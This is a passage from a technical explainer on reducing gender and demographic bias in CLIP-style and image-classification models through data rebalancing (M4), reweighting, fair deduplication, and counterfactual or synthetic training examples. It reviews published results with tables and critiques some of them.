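Generators like Stable Diffusion read the prompt with CLIP's text encoder and never run its image encoder when generating an image, so the Stable Diffusion result doesn't conflict with the finding that CLIP's image encoder is the more biased one. Correcting the image encoder therefore won't help a team working on Stable Diffusion, however well the corrected encoder scores on VisoGender. The team has to address the text encoder, either directly or by going down to individual neurons linked to gender. If it only rebalances the generator's training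 images and keeps the text encoder frozen, the prompt vectors will still contain any skew the encoder learned from OpenAI's data.

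## Rebalancing and filtering the training data

A team that trains its own model can correct the data before training. In the earlier dataset of 500 men and 500 women, with 80 male and 20 female engineers, removing 120 images (60 of male engineers and 60 of women who are not engineers) brings both biases to 0.

The deletion also makes engineers rarer. They fall from 10 percent of the dataset to 4.5 percent, so the model has less to learn from about engineers of either gender. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe joint balancing, which avoids this by giving each image the weight

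weight = P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

For a male engineer this is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.08 = 0.625, the same weight as in the earlier example, and for a female engineer it is 2.5. To delete images in these proportions, the team has to keep all the female engineers, who have the highest weight, and cut the other groups to match. This leaves 20 engineers and 180 other people of each gender. Engineers still make up 10 percent of the data, but the team has lost 600 images instead of 120.

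Counting by hand works for one label and two groups, but a web-scale dataset has hundreds of occupations and many overlapping groups. Deleting one photograph of a young female doctor changes several counts at once.

### How M4 chooses what to keep

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this problem, Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping that pair. The weights should satisfy

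| E[ q (sₖ − πₖ) ] | ≤ ε_R for every group k

| E[ q (sₖ − πₖ) yᵣ ] | ≤ ε_D for every group k and label r

where sₖ, πₖ and yᵣ have the same meaning as in the definitions of bias, and ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The upper condition limits representation bias and the lower one limits association bias.

In the engineer example, the group is men and the target is one half, so each man contributes +0.5 and each woman −0.5. These contributions cancel out over the whole dataset, but over the engineers alone they add up to 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30, or 0.03 per image in the dataset, so the data violate the condition on association. Giving male engineers a weight of 0.25 fixes that, but women then outnumber men by 60 in weighted terms, and the condition on representation fails, at −0.03. Also giving the women who are not engineers a weight of 0.875 satisfies both conditions, and matches the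 solution found by hand.

With many labels there may be no weights that satisfy every condition. M4 therefore treats the conditions as soft, and minimises

½ E[ u (q − η)² ] + V × (sum of all violations)

while keeping the average weight equal to η, the share of the data that the team wants to retain. A violation is the amount by which a condition exceeds its tolerance. The squared term keeps the weights close to η, so that the algorithm doesn't single out images without a reason. The factor u is an optional score for how useful an example is, such as its image quality, and M4 moves the weights of useful examples less. V sets how much a violation costs compared with uneven weights.

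Making a yes-or-no choice about each image would be an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient way to solve it exactly is known. M4 avoids this by giving images fractional weights and then using those weights to select images at random. It reads the examples one at a time and keeps a penalty for each condition. If male engineers have had too much weight so far, their penalty rises and the next male engineer gets a lower weight. The number of examples M4 needs before the penalties settle depends on the number of groups and labels, not on the size of the dataset. That makes it practical for billions of images, where some earlier methods would have to solve one very large linear program.

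The labels come from an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions, which can disagree. In one example, the caption mentions a male doctor asleep on a couch, but the classifier detects a woman. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues keep both labels and require M4 to remove the correlation between gender and occupation for every combination of them. Merged labels may look balanced if a job is associated with men in the images and with women in the captions, even though each encoder still trains on skewed data.

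### What M4 did to CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images. They used two model sizes and two vector lengths, and repeated each setup with three random seeds. M4 could keep at most 90 percent of the data and still meet its conditions, so balancing removed a tenth of the pairs, about the same share as in the engineer example.

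They compared the original data with two corrected versions. In the "balanced" version, M4 equalised the number of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In the "proxies" version, it also removed the correlation between gender and 42 things that might connect gender with a job. A language model suggested the list, which includes briefcases (managers), benches (judges), scrubs, sewing and vacuum cleaners.

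To measure representation bias, the researchers showed each model 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of them without people, and compared the average probabilities it assigned to "man" and "woman". Training on more of the original data did not reduce the bias, but training on either corrected version did. The proxies were particularly useful for models with long vectors and a lot of training. This makes sense because a model that links cars with men will assign a higher probability to "man" even when the picture shows an empty car.

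The results for association bias were less favourable to proxies. The researchers measured how much the probability of each occupation differed between men and women in two sets of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and a set of everyday scenes called MIAP. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse, and balancing reduced it, but adding the proxies lost part of this benefit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions compete with the original ones. M4 can make only a fixed number of deletions, so using some to separate gender from phones and toothbrushes leaves fewer to separate gender from nursing. A team that mainly cares about occupations might do better without the proxies.

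Many teams start from a finished model, so it matters whether balanced data still help late in training. The runs that switched between original and balanced data partway through tested this. Representation bias depended heavily on which data came last, even when they made up only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, and the order made little difference.

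One possible explanation is that representation bias on neutral pictures depends mostly on where the vectors for "man" and "woman" lie, and a short run can move two vectors. Association bias involves a separate association for each occupation, and pictures of any one occupation are a small part of the data. Whatever the reason, a team that balances only the last tenth of training can expect most of the reduction in representation bias that late balancing can achieve, but only a fraction of the reduction in association bias that full balancing would achieve. If a team pretrains on balanced data and finishes on ordinary web data, it will probably lose much of the improvement in representation bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

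The lower bias scores do not seem to come from an inability to tell men from women, since the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how well the models recognised gender.

### Why classification improved and retrieval got worse

Balancing improved image classification on average and made retrieval (matching pictures with their captions) worse. Both effects were statistically significant, with p below 10⁻⁵. Neither has much to do with stereotypes. M4 can only correct gender imbalances by deleting pictures of people, and an object detector found about 25 percent fewer adults in the balanced data. Most ImageNet categories are animals and objects, so a model that has seen relatively more of those does better. In COCO, the main retrieval test, about 40 percent of the images have captions that mention people. (This is a rough figure, because the keyword search also counted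 a mother elephant and a cat that "grooms itself".)

The researchers checked this explanation by deleting pictures of people at random, without balancing them. Classification improved and retrieval worsened in the same way. They also kept the pictures and rewrote the captions, replacing "female" with "person" and "she" with "the person", which nearly removed the effect on quality. They left this approach for future work. One risk is that a model may not learn what "she" and "he" mean if too few captions contain them.

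The loss in retrieval may also be avoidable. In a further experiment, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. They discarded pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, then trained one model with M4 (including proxies) and one without M4, on 10 billion examples each. To measure association bias, they had the model pick which of a random man and a random woman better fitted an occupation, such as nurse. The score is the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman.

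| Measure (percent) | Without M4 | With M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without labelled examples | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption among the top 5 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right image among the top 5 | 73.4 | 73.7 |

Bias fell by 12 to 28 percent and nothing got worse, but the remaining bias is large. A score of 38.8 means the model picked one gender about 69 percent of the time for the most skewed occupation, and 29.9 means about 65 percent. The gains in quality are small, have no error margins, and could be noise. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit better data and a better architecture for avoiding the earlier loss in retrieval, but these models also trained on ten times as many examples, so it's hard to say which change was responsible. I would not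 expect a smaller team with noisier data to get the same result automatically.

Google has since applied these filters to its released models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that the large version of the original SigLIP associated about 85.5 percent of random images with "man" rather than "woman", a representation bias of 35.5 percent. For the SigLIP 2 model of the same size, the bias was 7.3 percent. This improvement is much larger than any in the association results, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of M4, because SigLIP 2 also has additional training objectives and multilingual data. Their other fairness measure, accuracy across income levels and world regions, hardly changed. Neither measure shows whether the model still associates nurses with women.

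### Deleting images or weighting them

M4's weights could also scale each example's contribution to the loss, which would keep all the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose to delete examples instead because earlier studies of image classifiers had favoured deletion.

The main argument against weights is that they can have little effect on overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Once such a model classifies all 20 female engineers correctly and with confidence, multiplying their near-zero loss by 2.5 changes almost nothing. Deleting male engineers changes what the model learns because it weakens the shortcut "man, therefore engineer". *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that increasing model size raised worst-group error when models were trained with weights and lowered it when they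 were trained on balanced subsets. On celebrity faces, a large model trained with deletion had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a small model trained with weights. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent.

Another argument for resampling over reweighting comes from how neural networks train, in many small steps that each depend on a random batch. Multiplying the loss on examples of female engineers by 2.5 has the same average effect on the model as drawing those examples 2.5 times as often, but it produces less frequent, larger changes. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) attributes resampling's advantage to this step-by-step training, using cases simple enough to analyse exactly.

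In practice the difference in accuracy may be modest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5 percent with no correction, 78.4 percent when they drew rare groups more often, and 78.8 percent when they cut every group to the size of the smallest. Their celebrity dataset has only 1,387 blond men, so cutting the groups left about 5,500 of nearly 163,000 faces. The model started from pretrained weights, which is probably why so little data was enough. A training pass took 5 minutes instead of 33, and training was also more stable in long runs with deletion, so Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

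*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) notes that for smaller models that can't fit all their data, weighting is preferable to deletion because it uses every example. CLIP may be closer to that case than its size suggests, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that it is trained on billions of pairs only a few times each and has little chance to memorise them. Weighting might therefore work for CLIP too, but they tested only deletion. For classifiers, a more recent overview in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites evidence that both approaches are competitive on common benchmarks.

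### When cleaning adds bias

Developers usually remove training data for reasons other than fairness. They filter out pornography, blurred pictures and duplicates, which can unintentionally change the balance of groups. The comparison of CLIP models above linked a quality filter with more bias but could not isolate the filter's effect. In 2022, OpenAI did isolate the effect of a filter.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI trained classifiers to find these images and set them to catch nearly all of them, even though this caused many false alarms. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the filtered data and another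 on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suggests two reasons: web data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may be biased against images of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both again for the next generation of the model.

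These percentages look too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the two words had been equally common, "woman" would have gone from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined uses. Perhaps the filters removed far more women in some contexts than in others, or the model amplified a small shift. A team that checks only overall word counts could easily miss the problem, so it should also check generated pictures.

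OpenAI corrected the bias with weights. Its toy example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a filter that removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and doubling the loss on every dog restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected category, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

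weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier has to be fairly weak, because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes, and its scores would no longer reflect that the surviving pictures of women resemble many of the deleted ones. OpenAI used a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model.

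After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the prompts that had revealed the problem. So loss weights can work on a large generator, regardless of how well they work on classifiers. But the weights were meant to match the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already produced too many male CEOs, so the method corrects only the bias that the filter added.

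### Deduplication

Removing near-identical images makes training cheaper and makes a generator less likely to reproduce its training pictures. OpenAI deleted almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's data this way, and human judges slightly preferred the images generated by the model trained on the remaining data. But which picture is kept from each set of similar ones can affect the balance of groups.

*FairDeDup*, by Slyman, Lee and colleagues, studies SemDeDup, a popular method for removing near-duplicate images from a dataset. SemDeDup turns every image into a CLIP vector, divides the dataset into 50,000 clusters, and finds images within each cluster whose vectors are nearly the same. From each set of near-duplicates, it keeps only the image farthest from the centre of the cluster. These sets can include photographs of different doctors in similar poses.

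Their alternative, FairDeDup, changes only the choice of which image to keep. The user describes groups in words, which CLIP turns into vectors. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks how closely the images it has kept so far resemble each description. From the next set of near-duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description. It does this separately for each cluster, because otherwise it could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses. The selection takes about an hour on a machine with 32 processors, much less time than the training.

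The researchers then trained CLIP models on LAION-400M and on versions that each method had reduced to half the size. On FACET, they measured the difference in recall between groups, or how much more often the model correctly recognised the occupations of people in one group than in another. On FairFace, they measured Max Skew for queries such as "a photo of a smart person". Lower values are better in every row of the table except the first.

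| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right label among the top 5 | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Recall gap by gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Recall gap by gender, worst occupation | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Recall gap by skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Recall gap, middle-aged and young, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Max Skew by gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
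| Max Skew by race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Max Skew by age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup made the gender measures worse, and FairDeDup undid much of that without visibly reducing accuracy. For race, both methods did better than the full dataset. For age, FairDeDup did worse than SemDeDup on two of the measures shown, even though its list of groups included age. Slyman and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these comparisons, so I put little weight on differences of a few thousandths. The change in gender skew, from 0.153 to 0.125, is more convincing.

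In a smaller test on FACET, which has human labels, 32.9 percent of the people were women or belonged to another gender minority before deduplication. After SemDeDup the figure was 31.9 percent, and after FairDeDup it was 32.3 percent, averaged over ten runs. So FairDeDup recovered a bit over a third of the loss. It can't do much when the clustering has already put, say, male and female dancers in different clusters, because each set of near-duplicates then contains only one gender. It also relies on CLIP to recognise the groups, so CLIP's biases affect which pictures count as a match.

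### Are balanced data enough?

The best-known objection to rebalancing is that a model can be biased even if its training data are balanced. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with classifiers that recognise objects in COCO photographs and actions in imSitu images. They deleted images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They then measured "leakage", which is how accurately a separate network can guess a person's gender, first from the correct labels for the picture ("fork, table, cake") and then from the classifier's outputs. Accuracy no better than 50 percent means no leakage.

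A model also makes mistakes, which blur the information in its outputs. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model. They define bias amplification as

amplification = leakage from the model − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

| Dataset | Training images | Leakage, correct labels | Leakage, model | Amplification | F1 score |
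|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Balancing nearly eliminated leakage from the labels but did not reduce amplification. It also left so few images that the classifiers had much lower F1 scores (missed labels and false alarms both lower F1).

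I think these numbers support a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. On COCO, balancing removed about a third of the leakage from the model, which fell from 20.5 to 13.2 points above chance. Amplification stayed the same because leakage from the data fell too. On imSitu, leakage from the model fell only from 26.9 to 24.8 points. The comparison is also biased towards finding amplification, because Wang and colleagues measured leakage from the data with yes-or-no labels and leakage from the model with its raw scores. Raw scores contain more information than labels, so whether "cooking" scores 3.1 or 3.4 may reveal a person's gender even when the model's label is the same.

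Still, the model must have learned gender-related features from somewhere, and Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and nobody has labelled them. The model may learn that children are a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in the rest of the data, it will wrongly predict cooking for women more often. This is the cockpit problem again, and M4's proxies are meant to solve it. But a list of 42 items omits most of the things that could act as proxies, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that balancing an incomplete set can strengthen the dependence on gender.

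Schrouff and colleagues ran a test in which they controlled all the features. They trained a model to tell small digits from large ones in pictures of handwritten digits, with an added coloured strip that usually matched the answer. On test images where the colour no longer helped, the model was right 72 percent of the time overall and 38 percent in its worst group. Jointly balancing the training data by digit and colour raised these figures to 88 and 84 percent. Balancing works well when the colour is the only misleading feature.

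Then they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colour. Overall accuracy was 65 percent and worst-group accuracy was 56 percent. In another version, the colour of the strip depended on the digit and the misleading attribute together, so balancing could not separate them, and worst-group accuracy was zero. Photographs of people at work are probably more like these harder versions than the easy one, since clothing, for example, can depend on both a person's job and their gender.

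Schrouff and colleagues' results on real photographs lie in between. For recognising blond hair in pictures of celebrities, balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 31 to 67 percent and overall accuracy from 79 to 84 percent. Starting from a pretrained network brought these to 73 and 87 percent. They attribute the large remaining gap to other features that correlate with hair colour. They also tried model debiasing on the unbalanced data, with a penalty for differences between men's and women's outputs. This almost eliminated the difference in error rates between genders, but worst-group accuracy fell to 15 percent, so data balancing was clearly the better choice for this task.

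Changing the training procedure sometimes reduces bias more than rebalancing the data does. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested M4 on predicting income from a standard table of census records, it cut the difference in predictions between men and women from 18.6 to 9.1 points. A method that changes the training procedure cut it to 1.0, but raised the error rate from 14.5 percent to 16.4, compared with 15.6 for M4.

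These results make it reasonable to balance the data and then correct the model. Wang and colleagues did so with adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict gender from the classifier's internal vectors and trains the classifier to prevent this. On COCO, adversarial training on the original data reduced leakage from 70.5 to 64.9 percent, while F1 fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. On balanced data, it reduced leakage to 54.9 percent, close to chance, but F1 was 39.0. Most of the drop in F1 came from discarding nearly three quarters of the images to balance the data, which a team with billions of image-text pairs would not have to do.

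Combining the two can also backfire. In the digit test with the green cross, Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on balanced data and added a penalty for using anything related to colour. Accuracy in the worst group dropped to chance. The penalty probably pushed the model to rely on the cross alone, the one misleading feature the balancing didn't cover.

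## Adding counterfactual and synthetic examples

Rebalancing can only use the images a team already has. Suppose the dataset of 500 men and 500 women contained 98 male engineers and 2 female ones. Joint balancing by deletion would keep the 2 women, cut the other groups to match, and leave 40 of the 1,000 images. Keeping every image would mean giving the images of the 2 women a weight of 25 each, and a large model could memorise those images. If there were no female engineers, the weight formula would divide by zero, and adding examples would be the only way to teach the model about them. Adding examples is probably also the better choice when the dataset has only a few.

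The other reason to add examples is that a model can learn bias through proxies for a protected attribute. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, point out that a model can still link men with the combination of a dog, a pizza and a couch even when each object on its own is balanced across genders. It can also use unlabelled features, such as the colours in a picture. A counterfactual example, a copy in which only the protected attribute changes, avoids the need to list these proxies. If every photograph of a male pilot is paired with a copy showing a woman in the same seat, cockpits appear equally often with both genders, as does everything else the edit leaves unchanged.

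### Making a counterfactual pair

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) built one of the largest datasets of this kind, *SocialCounterfactuals*. They first used templates to generate captions that combine an opening phrase, two attributes and an occupation, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". With four opening phrases, 260 occupations, and attributes for race, gender and physical characteristics, this gave 54,080 captions in 3,120 sets. The captions in a set differ only in the attributes.

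The images are harder to produce, because a small change to a prompt can make Stable Diffusion draw a different room. Howard and colleagues addressed this with Prompt-to-Prompt. While the generator turns noise into a picture, it computes maps of how strongly each word affects each region. Prompt-to-Prompt shares these maps between the pictures in a set, which keeps the pose and background similar. Sharing them for too many steps can block changes that need a different shape, such as a heavier body. The best number of steps varies, so the researchers chose it at random and made 100 versions of every set, for a total of 5.4 million images.

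Then they filtered out the failures in three rounds:

- CLIP compared each image with its caption and with the other images in its set, and the researchers discarded sets with a similarity below 0.2.
- A classifier removed sexual or otherwise unsafe images, 0.9 to 2.7 percent of the total.
- CLIP checked whether the intended attributes were recognisable in enough of a set's images, with thresholds fitted to human judgements.

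In a sample of 100 sets that varied race and gender, 90.8 percent of the images matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5 percent did after it. Only 170,832 images remained after filtering, about 3 percent of those generated. Sets that varied race and physical characteristics had the lowest pass rate, under 1 percent, probably because each has 30 images that can be faulty. The last filter also favours people whose appearance CLIP scores as typical of their group, so the dataset may show a narrower range of people than the captions suggest.

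Researchers can also edit real photographs. *Balancing the Picture* cropped the person out of a COCO photograph, gave the crop to an editing model with an instruction such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back. Its filter found the pictures of people most similar to each edit, and accepted the edit if enough of those pictures were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. About a third of the 11,541 photographs had both an acceptable male version and an acceptable female version. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 83.9 percent of the edits before filtering and 95.5 percent after. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the filter also used CLIP's vectors.

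### Why the caption has to match

If someone edits a photograph of a male doctor to show a woman but keeps the caption "a man in a white coat takes his patient's pulse", CLIP's training objective pulls a picture of a woman towards "man" and "his". The model learns that a woman in a white coat is a man, rather than that women can be doctors. Changing only the caption causes the same error in reverse. If both change, "white coat" and "patient" appear with a man and with a woman, while the words for gender stay correct.

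The alternative is a caption that is true of both versions. In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about 8,300 captions for some 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup", and removed any words for gender or race. An image generator made three base pictures for each caption. Another program marked the hair, face, arms and legs in each picture, and an inpainting model redrew these regions from prompts to show four different people, leaving the clothes, tools and room the same. They fine-tuned CLIP on the roughly 100,000 resulting images with a modified loss function. As with the neutral captions that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried, a team would still need other data to teach the model the words "he" and "she".

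Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their race and gender pairs with matching captions, and tested it on occupations that were not in the training set. Max Skew on synthetic pictures fell from 1.02 to 0.77. (With 12 combinations of race and gender, it can go as high as 2.5.) It fell less on photographs of real people, from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, a set of photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene. Accuracy on ImageNet also dropped noticeably, from 59.3 to 55.4 percent. Howard and colleagues suggest mixing in real data to reduce this loss, though doing so is risky.

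### Synthetic patients

Synthetic examples can be entirely new rather than copies of real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, July 2026) uses generated chest scans of patients who never existed to train classifiers that detect COVID-19. Some combinations of age and sex are rare in the real data, and classifiers do badly on these groups even when overall accuracy is close to perfect.

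The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 62,829 real CT images, each a single slice through the chest, with prompts that gave the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They then generated 2,000 slices for each of the 20 combinations of two sexes, five age groups and two diagnoses. They trained a classifier on these 40,000 slices, then fine-tuned it on between 1 and 100 percent of a separate real training set. They fine-tuned at a tenth of the earlier learning rate to adjust the classifier without overwriting what it had learned.

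They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of infected and healthy slices that the classifier labels correctly, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and missed infections. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. The table shows the average score across ten groups defined by sex and age, and the score of the worst group.

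| Training data | Average MCC | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Rebalanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.52 |

Rebalancing the real data slightly improved the worst group's score but lowered the average score. Pretraining on synthetic patients and then fine-tuning on 1 percent of the real data gave much better worst-group and average scores. Ibrahim and colleagues report this average as 0.83 in one place and 0.805 in another. Fine-tuning on all the real data added only about 0.06 to the average.

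The order of training and the balance of the synthetic data both help to explain the gain. Mixing almost the same data in a single run gave a worst-group score of 0.16 instead of 0.52, probably because, with 80 synthetic slices for every real one, the real slices had too little influence to correct the generator's mistakes. When the synthetic patients had the same mix of ages and sexes as the real ones, the average score was about 0.12 lower and stayed below that of real data alone, however much real data the fine-tuning used.

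Ibrahim and colleagues' claim of a hundredfold reduction in real data is misleading. They trained their generator on 62,829 real slices with known age, sex and diagnosis, more than the whole training set it was supposed to replace. They also used another 22,397 real slices to decide when to stop training each classifier. The test patients appear to include people whose scans were used to train the generator, based on the description of the data split. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because unbalanced synthetic data from the same generator didn't help. But it could still inflate the scores for rare groups, which had few people in the generator's training data.

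The comparison with rebalancing is also weaker than it looks. The researchers call the rebalanced subset "demographically-balanced" in one passage and "class-balanced" in others. If they only equalised the numbers of healthy and infected patients, the comparison provides little evidence about rebalancing by age and sex. The synthetic patients may not be well balanced by age either, because a separate classifier identified the intended age group in only 33 to 37 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for guessing, though age may just be hard to see in one slice of a chest.

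The study also tests image classifiers that choose between two answers. It doesn't show that the same method would make CLIP or an assistant less biased, since those models learn from captions as well.

Other medical studies have also found that synthetic images improve fairness, so the general approach has better support than the hundredfold figure. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) pretrained models on synthetic chest X-rays and fine-tuned them on real ones, which improved accuracy and fairness across five international datasets. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), synthetic X-rays reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6 percent on images from a source not used in training.

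### When the rare group almost disappears

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of synthetic data depends on the severity of the bias. They used the blond-hair task from CelebA, along with Waterbirds and UTKFace. The Waterbirds task is to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against the expected background. The UTKFace task is to recognise gender, and they selected the training faces so that most females are adults and most males are children.

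Researchers generated 5,000 images per group with Stable Diffusion, kept the 75 percent that CLIP scored highest, and trained a classifier on them. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the biased real data, since retraining the whole network could have brought the bias back.

Plain Stable Diffusion often produced pictures unlike those in the dataset, so the researchers also tried DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures to link an invented word to their subject. Because DreamBooth works best for a single object, such as one particular dog, and blond men vary much more, the researchers divided each group into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tuned a generator on each cluster.

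The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the "extreme" rows, 99.9 percent of the training images fit the stereotype. Group DRO, a form of model debiasing, trains the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Plain Stable Diffusion | Clustered DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 47.8 | 88.9 | 76.4 | 84.1 |
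| CelebA, extreme | 31.7 | 27.2 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| Waterbirds, original | 63.7 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 88.1 |
| Waterbirds, extreme | 29.0 | 23.5 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| UTKFace, original | 74.3 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| UTKFace, extreme | 31.0 | 30.5 | 67.8 | 60.5 |

On the original datasets, Group DRO outperformed training with every kind of synthetic data. When the rare groups were almost absent from the data, it did no better than ordinary training, while the synthetic images still worked. This makes sense because Group DRO can only use the examples it has, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on many images of blond men. The comparison is therefore between methods with and without outside data. For a team with about a thousand examples of its rarest group, as in CelebA, these figures give little reason to start generating images.

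Adding and rebalancing can also work together. When Basu and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images and then retrained all of it on a balanced subset of real CelebA images, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.8 percent, matching Group DRO. The retraining did not help on the two smaller datasets. As in the medical study, mixing real and synthetic images in one run was worse than using them in sequence, and on CelebA it gave a worst-group accuracy of only 48.3 percent.

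### Edits that reveal the group

One reason mixing real and generated pictures can fail is that generated pictures contain small artifacts, such as unusual textures, that a model can detect even if people can't. Suppose 70 of 100 photographs show men, roughly the proportion in COCO, and the other 30 show women. A team then adds a copy of each photograph, edited to change the person's gender. The dataset now has 100 men and 100 women, but 70 of the 100 edited pictures show women, compared with 30 of the 100 originals. The model can learn that an edited picture usually shows a woman.

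Hirota and colleagues tested this by redrawing a random body part, such as a hand, in their test photographs. This didn't change anyone's gender, so predictions should have stayed about the same. An image classifier trained on real and edited pictures predicted 3.2 men for every woman on the original photographs and 0.6 on the redrawn ones. A captioning model's ratio fell from 2.5 to 0.8. The ratio for BLIP-2, a larger captioning model, fell less, from 2.3 to 1.8.

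To remedy this, they train only on edited images, with the person redrawn in every one, so that the artifacts appear equally often with both genders. The same classifier then gave ratios of 2.1 and 2.0. They also compared the two versions with resampling on COCO. In the table, mean average precision measures how well a classifier recognises objects. The gender ratio measures how unbalanced its gender guesses are when the person is masked, and is ideally 1. Leakage here is the model's leakage minus that of the correct labels, and is ideally 0.

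| Training data | Mean average precision | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Common combinations cut | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Originals plus edited twins | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Edited pictures only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Edited pictures alone gave the best result on both bias measures and barely lowered accuracy, whereas both kinds of resampling lowered it by several points. This is the most direct evidence that adding examples can work better than rebalancing on ordinary photographs. But leakage remained above half its original level, so the edits did not remove every clue.

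### Stereotypes and unintended changes

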